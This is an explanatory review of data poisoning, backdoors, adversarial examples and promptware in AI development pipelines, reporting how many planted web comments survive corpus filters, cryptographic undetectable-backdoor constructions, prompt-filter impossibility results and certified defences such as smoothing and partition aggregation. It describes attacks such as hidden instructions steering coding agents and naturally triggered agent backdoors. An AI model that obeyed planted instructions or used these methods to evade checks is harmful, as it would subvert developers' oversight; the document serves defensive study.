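# Data poisoning, adversarial examples and promptware in AI development pipelines, and what automated checks can catch

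## Where outside material enters an AI development pipeline, and where checks stand

An AI development pipeline consists of the steps from collecting data to releasing a model, and the software and AI agents that carry them out. Much of what enters the pipeline comes from outside the developer's company. A large language model typically first learns to predict text from a vast number of web pages written by strangers. Its developer then adds examples from contractors, open-source software packages and sometimes a model that somebody else trained. Anyone who can alter one of these inputs has some chance of altering the resulting model. Developers therefore add automated checks, which are programs or models that accept, reject or flag items without a person reading them. How much these checks catch is a central question in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn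 from data.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field's terms. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker acts during training or after deployment, and by what the attacker controls, which may be training data, the model, source code or the documents that a finished system reads.

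### From web page to training corpus

When a developer trains a language model from scratch, the first step is collection, in which a crawler downloads pages from the web. Site owners control their own pages, and commenters control a small part of other people's. Some public datasets are lists of links rather than copies, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and put new content where the link points. Vassilev and colleagues describe a defence that uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that the dataset's provider computes from the content and the downloader computes again. Hashes are one form of provenance, a verifiable record of where data, code or a model came from and whether it was changed. A matching hash shows that the content has not changed since the provider recorded it, so this check does not detect content that was already malicious at that time.

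Filtering comes next and removes most crawled text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an outsider's text would survive, using the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with short question-and-answer texts and ran the copies through the pipeline. Text extraction, which strips out menus and layout, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rule-based filters for length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest. Together the three filters let through 5.5%. Over the whole path from crawled page to training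 corpus, the figure is 0.13%.

Pages that kept their natural comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from poisoned pages significant. So the filters removed much of the poison only because they remove most pages, poisoned or not. Even 0.13% of pages is not negligible, since Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, a number that earlier training experiments found sufficient for planting hidden behaviour. The estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances, since it treats every page with comments as open to attack, whereas moderators and spam filters would delete some of an automated campaign's posts. Poisoning through advertisements did not work, because their content does not appear in the text that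 crawlers save.

Many developers add content moderation to the quality filter to remove harmful or policy-violating text. This helps against poison that looks harmful, but *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports that benign-looking samples in the data for later training can pass content inspection and weaken a model's safeguards.

### Training, borrowed components and release

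Text that survives goes into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns general patterns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, which can be a word, a pattern or a situation.

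Post-training comes next. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it as a series of stages, each drawing on potentially untrusted data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a rater has marked the better one. Developers either train a separate reward model on those pairs and use its scores in reinforcement learning, or train the language model on the pairs directly. The people who write the examples and rate the responses can tamper with this data. Fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, and an attacker could become one, although *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than they have studied web poisoning.

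Clean data in later training stages does not necessarily undo poisoning during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands to a computer. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally on the target's machines, the largest agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger. The figure was 10.5% for a rarer trigger, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

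The 0.13% that Graf and colleagues found is a share of pages, not tokens, so it isn't comparable to this 0.1%. It assumes an attacker who comments on every page that allows it, and each of those pages would contain fewer than 40 planted words on average. Comments would presumably make up well under 0.1% of all tokens. Hu and colleagues still recorded some successes at one poisoned token in 200,000, which looks attainable through comments, though their poison consisted of whole documents written for the purpose.

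Many developers skip pretraining and start from a model published by someone else. Whoever controls the published file can change the model directly rather than through its training data, which NIST calls model poisoning. The file may contain ordinary malicious code, which a model-file scanner can look for much as antivirus software would. Separately, the weights may contain a backdoor, which involves no suspicious code, and Vassilev and colleagues consider existing scanning practice inadequate for detecting it. An attacker who controls a software package used in training can also interfere without touching any data. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the attacker manipulates the random numbers used in training to lower the model's accuracy on chosen categories.

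Before release, the developer evaluates the model, but attackers design backdoors to pass this check. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Even a correct evaluation may not apply to the released version. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a result in which the full-precision model looks benign while the compressed version is harmful. Testing only the full-precision model would miss that harm.

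### Attacks that leave the weights alone

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make an already trained model give a wrong output. The attacker needs no access to the training data, as Li, Zhao and colleagues note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026). The standard examples are images, such as an altered stop sign that a car's vision system classifies as a speed limit sign. Several of the checks in a development pipeline are also trained models, including the quality classifier in Dolma 3, and an attacker can in principle craft a document to score highly on that classifier.

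Prompt injection is text, image or audio that a language model is given as material to process but follows as an instruction. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, and models do not reliably tell them apart. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in content the user did not write, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that the more elaborate of these attacks should have their own name. They define promptware as prompts built to act as malware by using the permissions of the application whose model reads them, in up to seven stages from first access to final objective. They exclude conventional software exploits such as memory corruption, even when these target an AI application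 and do the same damage, because prompts do not trigger them.

The coding agent, an AI system that reads a software project, edits files and runs commands, is the part of a pipeline most exposed to malicious instructions. Its model reads source files, bug reports, package documentation and web pages, and anyone who can write to one of these can try to give it instructions. If the agent maintains the code that filters training data, an instruction hidden in a package's documentation could change which data the next model learns from.

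These attacks differ in when they happen and what they change. Data poisoning happens before or during training and changes the weights, so its effects last as long as the model does. An adversarial example comes after training and changes one output. Prompt injection also comes after training and, when the model runs an agent, changes the agent's actions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks along similar lines and labels prompt injection "transient", meaning confined to a single session. That label fits the weights but is less accurate for the consequences, because a hijacked agent's edits to a file remain after the session ends.

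The agentic backdoor of Hu and colleagues spans training and deployment, because the attacker acts before training and the result is an agent's action. It also calls into question the NIST taxonomy's requirement that a backdoor attacker control both the training data and the later input. If the trigger occurs naturally on the victim's machine, control of the training data is enough.

### Which check stands where

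Developers and researchers place different checks at different entry points, roughly as follows.

| Entry point | Who outside can alter it | Usual check | What the check examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and lists of links | Site owners, commenters, buyers of domains | Provenance record; quality filter | Whether content matches its published hash; whether a page resembles good text |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Contractors and raters | Outlier detector | Whether an example differs statistically from the rest |
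| Downloaded models | Whoever publishes or can replace the file | Model-file scanner; backdoor scanner | Malicious code in the file; signs of a trigger in the weights or outputs |
| Software packages | Maintainers and contributors | Provenance record | Whether the package is the one its maintainers published |
| Inputs to a finished model | Users, and authors of anything it processes | Input classifier | Signs of manipulation in the input |
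| Files, pages and tool output that a coding agent reads | Anyone who can write to them | Input classifier; action rule | Hidden instructions; whether the agent may take the action it proposes |

Unlike the others, the action rule can depend only on what the agent is about to do, regardless of where an attack came from. Progent, one of the systems that Villa and colleagues review, allows or blocks each tool call according to a written policy. It does not protect against attacks on the agent's text output, and its guarantees are only as good as the policy.

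### How to measure a check

A check's recall is the share of malicious items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 harmless documents and 250 malicious ones, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter flags 225 malicious documents and misses 25. It also flags 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the flagged documents are malicious. Deleting everything flagged would lose only 1% of the harmless documents, but having a person review the flagged documents first would mean reading more than 10,000 of them.

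Whether catching 90% is good enough depends on the attack. If the attacker needs 250 documents in the corpus and only 25 survive, the attack may well fail. With promptware, a single success can be enough. Against an input classifier with a recall of 99%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The number of tries also matters when interpreting an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Hu and colleagues' figure of 92.7% counts a request as a success if any of 32 tries succeeded, so the rate per try is equal or lower.

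Recall and false positive rate both describe a check's performance on a particular set of items, and the choice of malicious items matters a great deal. A static test runs the defence against a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. The measurement by Graf and colleagues is closer to a static test. They assume an attacker who can run publicly released filters while composing comments, but they planted ordinary question-and-answer text. Someone who kept rewording until a page passed might do better than 5.5%, though perhaps not much better, since the filters judge the whole page and a short comment is a small part of it. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They acknowledge that this is slow work, and new defences often look very strong until an attack appears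 that nobody had tested.

Evidence about these attacks and checks comes in five kinds, which support different conclusions. A proof can show that no attack within a stated limit can change the result, and a defence with such a proof is called a certified defence. The proof does not apply outside that limit, and Vassilev and colleagues report that widely used learning algorithms have no general security proofs of the sort cryptographers rely on. Training experiments, in which researchers deliberately poison a model, can establish cause and effect, but only at sizes a research budget allows. Tests of checks give a recall and a false positive rate for the attacks the testers chose. Case analysis follows a known attack step by step and can show which checks it got past, but not how often such attacks succeed. Only observation of public repositories and real incidents shows what attackers do,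 and it is limited to what somebody noticed.

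## Proofs: what detection can and cannot guarantee

Most proofs about backdoors and filters are modeled on proofs in cryptography. A researcher sets up a game between an attacker and a defender, fixes what each may see and how long each may compute, and proves which of them wins. A system is usually defined as secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible advantage in the game, and Villa and colleagues apply this definition to AI systems. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Many of the proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved, though encryption on the web relies on the same kind of assumption.

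With hidden backdoors, strong cryptography helps the attacker rather than the defender, because the attacker has the secret to protect and the auditor looking for it is in the position of a codebreaker.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a model that does well on the bank's test data. The company also keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. Whether the bank can detect this depends on what it may inspect. In the black-box setting, the bank can only submit inputs and read outputs. In the white-box setting, it has the complete model, including the weights, and the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable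 Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, a white-box auditor can run every check that a black-box auditor can, so a backdoor is harder to hide from a white-box auditor.

The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature checker that overrides the model's normal output whenever the input contains a valid signature. The bank could see a difference between this model and the original only by submitting a validly signed input, which would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

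Reading the weights would not help the bank compute a triggering input either, but it might reveal the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the black-box construction worked on image classifiers, though checking the signatures added considerable computation.

The white-box construction covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it undetectable for random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through one layer of random weights and trains only the layer after it, and for a similar kind of network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers apart from genuine random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe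 to be hard. Any efficient test for the backdoor would solve that problem, so if the problem is hard, no such test exists. But anyone who sees an ordinary input next to its triggering version can work out the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept because developers normally train a network after setting its weights at random, and the backdoor might not survive that training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, so the auditor knows what a clean model looks like. Nobody knows this for a trained language model. Later researchers extended white-box hiding to language models with indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes any two programs with the same behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently, but the technique remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural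 Networks* (2026) studies a form of hiding in deep networks that does not depend on limits to the auditor's computing power. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), some constructions are undetectable only in the sense that selected defences failed to find them.

All of these constructions require an attacker who controls the training run or the finished weights. In a development pipeline, that could be the publisher of a downloaded model or a company hired to train one. A provenance record that documents the data and the training code but not the source of the random numbers would not rule out the white-box attack.

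### What poisoned data can hide

An attacker who can only comment on web pages or write fine-tuning examples controls neither the weights nor the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on such attackers when they influence training only through labels, the answers paired with training inputs. The proof is about the rule that decides which inputs are triggers.

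If the poisoning works, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from labelled examples and produced a model that follows it on new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, training cannot install it. So an attacker who works only through labels cannot have a functioning backdoor that is also cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

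Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. Under the simple rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. The complicated rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly under this rule, but on new sequences both they and the defender's models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

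The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, but someone who inspects a model before release usually has none. Kaneko tried to supply them with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for strings that set off a backdoor. This worked fairly well for triggers made of up to eight strings that must all appear together, though it required more examples than a defender with perfect labels needed. With ten strings, most runs failed. The test was still somewhat favourable to the defender, because the search targeted the attacker's exact response, which a real defender would have to guess.

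Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It excludes attackers who optimize the poisoned inputs as well as the labels. It is unclear whether the theorem covers poisoned web pages in pretraining, because the attacker writes the whole text and the inputs that trigger the backdoor may look quite different from it. Still, the theorem gives a reason not to apply the results of Goldwasser and colleagues to every poisoned dataset. They themselves thought that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

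### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender can also check each input as it arrives, without changing the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when this can succeed. In their game, the attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f that outputs 0 or 1. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives a different output on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

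If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. The best defence fails with a probability proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to the one half that guessing would give. It works as follows:

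1. The defender draws a small random sample of inputs and labels them with the suspect function.
2. From this sample, the defender learns a fresh function and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

Because f and f* rarely disagree, a small sample will usually contain no input on which they do. The fresh functions therefore tend to behave like f, even when the suspect function is f*. But the sample must also be large enough to learn from, and more flexible models need larger samples, which makes defense harder. If the VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would mean little unless the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion. Large neural networks are very flexible, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.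 It would not cover common triggers, although ordinary testing has a better chance of finding those.

This defence also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For decision trees, which answer through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, their defence is faster than any learning algorithm when all inputs are equally likely. The defender checks whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch, since a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be deep in the tree.

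Christiano and colleagues show that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express practically any efficient computation. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, although trained networks are often hard to interpret for other reasons.

These results assume a random trigger, but real attackers choose theirs, as Hu and colleagues did with text that occurs naturally on the target's machines. The positive results therefore don't carry over directly to real attacks. The negative result does, because an attacker who can choose the trigger is at least as strong as one who must use a random one.

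### Detecting adversarial examples

An adversarial example alters the input rather than planting behaviour in the model. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting the alteration and refusing to answer is closer in difficulty to classifying the altered input correctly than it seems. A detector is robust on an input at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Such a detector can be used to build a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

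In the proof, the classifier receives an altered version of an image x, at most ε/2 away from x, and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts the altered version, the label is correct because that version is within ε of x. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the altered version for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, since x itself lies in that range. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly, and the classifier can return that label.

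This search would take far too long for a neural network, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. It does help in judging whether a claim about a detector is plausible, though it does not rule out good detectors. Researchers have struggled for years to build robust classifiers, and the available evidence suggests that the obstacle is a shortage of training data more than of computing power. If a claimed detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, the claim deserves suspicion, even if that classifier would be slow.

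Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best at the time. One detector's results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, implied 75% accuracy against attacks at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and researchers later broke many of them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors, including some of these 14, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

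Results for certified defences closely match the factor of two. One certified classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, and a certified detector had 37% when the limit was 8 levels.

The proof needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never greater than the total distance when going through a third. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which completely change one area of an image, does not meet this condition. Prompt injection seems even further from the theorem's setting, because an attacker may write an entire web page without staying close to an original.

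### Limits on filtering prompts and outputs

For language models, the closest counterpart is a result by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. Its designer may query the model while building it, but the filter has no access to the weights when it runs and must be significantly faster than the model. They prove that, for some models, there are prompts that elicit harmful output but that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

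The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but the filter doesn't. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, slower filters also fail, as long as they run in polynomial time. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them also have limits.

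The assumption that the filter is faster than the model is fairly realistic. A coding agent that works on a task for hours uses far more computation than a classifier that reads each input once. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary. That seems hasty, since a developer might well have one model that is good at writing code and another that uses just as much computation but is better at spotting attacks.

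A bigger gap between the theorem and practice is the model itself, which Ball and colleagues built for the proof and whose behaviour they concede may be contrived. They reply that attackers have turned artificial-looking weaknesses into real ones before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which the attackers stole over 60 million dollars. This is a good reason to keep looking for such weaknesses in deployed models, but it doesn't show that existing filters face one.

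Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters. For every model, there is another that runs about as fast and produces outputs that are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This matters only when harm is hard to judge, since they acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when judging harm is easy. Both cases occur in development pipelines. A simple rule can recognize an agent's attempt to upload a password file to an unknown server, but it may be much harder to judge whether an edit to a data filter will let more poison through.

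### Randomized smoothing

Some defences limit how far an attack can change the result rather than trying to detect the attack. A proof gives the size of that limit. Randomized smoothing does this for altered inputs. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no alteration smaller than a certain radius R can change this answer:

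R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

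Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change a single pixel by about 163 of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

In the proof, altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so an answer that won 90% of copies in one cannot lose its majority in the other. For two possible answers, Cohen and colleagues calculate the exact worst case. After a shift of length d, the original answer still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This probability stays above one half if d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), which is again 0.64 in the example.

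The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. At radius 3.0, they certified 12%, using one that was right on 44% of unaltered images. The defender can only estimate pA and pB by running the classifier many times, which leaves a small chance of error that more runs can make as small as desired. The method also suits images better than text, where changing one word can reverse an instruction.

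The theorem assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, so it holds even if that classifier contains a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a related result and propose smoothing as a way to neutralize backdoors without finding them. This works if the trigger changes the input by less than the noise can absorb. An attacker who knows the noise level in advance can design a larger trigger.

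### Partition aggregation

Partition aggregation applies a similar idea to training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed formula to assign each training item to one of many separate parts, based only on the item's content. The developer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every answer. A poisoned item affects only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote.

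Suppose 1,000 models vote, 620 for one answer and 300 for the runner-up. Each item that an attacker inserts or deletes can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 320 by two. After 160 changes, the two could be tied at 460. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the answers, so the result is certified against 160 insertions or deletions if the winner comes first in that order, and against 159 otherwise.

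Altering an item in place can change two votes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. Each altered item therefore counts twice, and the certificate covers 80 of them (79 if the order favours the runner-up).

How well this works depends on how much a model can learn from a small part of the data. On MNIST, an easy-to-learn set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, the number was nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each item to train several models in a structured way.

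There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of this limit, provided its models learn from as little data as possible. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work on a model trained without the poison.

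Large language models are a poor fit for this method because they need so much data. Splitting the 100 billion tokens that Hu and colleagues used for pretraining among 1,000 models would leave each with 100 million, making each much weaker than a single model trained on everything. Each answer would also require running all 1,000 models. To certify an answer against the 250 inserted documents that can be enough for a backdoor, the winning answer would need a lead of 500 votes, or 501 if ties go to the runner-up. Voting is also awkward because two good models will rarely write the same paragraph.

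*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) makes progress on the last problem. It presents what it describes as the first certificates for language generation, covering tokens, phrases and sentences, and applies them to instruction following, preference training and an agent's tool calls. Splitting the data is more practical in these later stages of training, which use less of it. But if all the voting models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote, and a certificate for the fine-tuning data would not cover it.

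### Why "no perfect detector" does not mean "useless detector"

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible", and Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems are much narrower than these statements. They prove that every efficient test fails for some backdoors and some models. A test could still catch most of the attacks people actually attempt, so the theorems don't imply that automated checks are a waste of effort.

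An attacker also needs enough access to use the construction. A company that trains the model can add a signature checker or tamper with the random numbers used in training, but someone who only posts comments on web pages can't.

Partial detection can make an attack harder even when the attacker knows about the check. In the web-comment attack that Graf and colleagues measured, if a further filter removed 90% of the surviving poison and the attacker could not adapt to it, the attacker would have to try ten times as many pages, between one and ten million. These proofs do not establish how far attackers can adapt, which has to be tested empirically.

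The pessimistic inference is closer to the truth for promptware, because attempts take little effort and one success may be enough. It is also closer to the truth for a model from an untrusted publisher, who can use any construction described here that is practical to build. If a scanner finds nothing in such a model, the model probably contains no backdoor of the kinds the scanner was built to find. That is useful to know, but it does little to rule out a backdoor hidden by a skilled publisher. For a model with important uses, it would be reasonable to give more weight to who trained it and how than to the scan result.

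## Training experiments: how much poison changes a model

An attacker who can only add text to a training set cannot use most of the cryptographic constructions above, but may still be able to plant a simpler backdoor. Researchers measure how much text this takes by poisoning models themselves. Until 2025 they usually expressed the amount as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Larger models need more data, so on this assumption they are harder to poison.

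### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

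The planted behaviour was to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it can be observed during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be detected only after the model has learned to refuse those requests when the trigger is absent.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how improbable a language model finds a text. If the model assigns the n tokens of the text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each given the tokens before it, then

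perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Each poisoned model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the researchers recorded how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly deteriorated at that point.

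The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size and with every amount of clean data, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack therefore still worked with more than 20 times as much clean text. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

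Graf and colleagues based their estimate for web comments on the figure of 250. But the documents in the training experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, hundreds of them gibberish, so an attacker who uses short comments may well need more than 250.

### Why the number matters more than the share

The 72 models all had the same kind of backdoor. To see whether the result held for another kind, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published versions from many points in training. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted a trigger that switches the output from English to German. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, even though the share of poison varied between 0.1% and 5%.

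The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. In another test, the researchers took versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end. They trained each on batches made up entirely of poison, using the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Four batches were enough to give the attack a high success rate in every case.

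A likely explanation is that more clean text does little to weaken the planted association, because it almost never contains the rare trigger. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly in a direction (the gradient) calculated from a batch of examples, and a clean batch contains nothing that directly contradicts the association. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset whatever dilution remains.

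Souly and colleagues found one exception to the rule that an attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned examples. When they packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 5,000 poisoned examples take up about 49 training steps if they make up a tenth of each batch, but only about 10 if they make up half. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but they leave this for others to test. A real attacker's few hundred documents would mostly land in different batches of a very large corpus, so the number of documents and the number of steps containing them would be nearly the same.

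The rule may not extend to poison without a trigger, which has to change a model's ordinary output. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mixed gibberish or language-switching text into the training data of four sizes of model. The models' sensitivity to a given rate of poison depended on their size and on how far training had progressed. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted comments that favoured one of two competing names. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the favoured name gained 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of tokens were poison, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. The effect looks gradual rather than like a threshold, but the number and share of poisoned tokens rise together in a model of fixed size, so these figures do not establish which matters.

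More complex behaviour may also take more poison. Souly and colleagues list this among the limits of their work, since the behaviours they tested, writing gibberish and switching language, are both simple. As a rough comparison, Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor sometimes worked with as few as 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained, and its success rate reached 92.7% with 100 million. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, so their experiment cannot show whether the amount of poison or its share of the training data matters either.

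For developers, this mainly means that adding clean data is a weak defence. But a filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, the number at which this particular attack failed.

### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples

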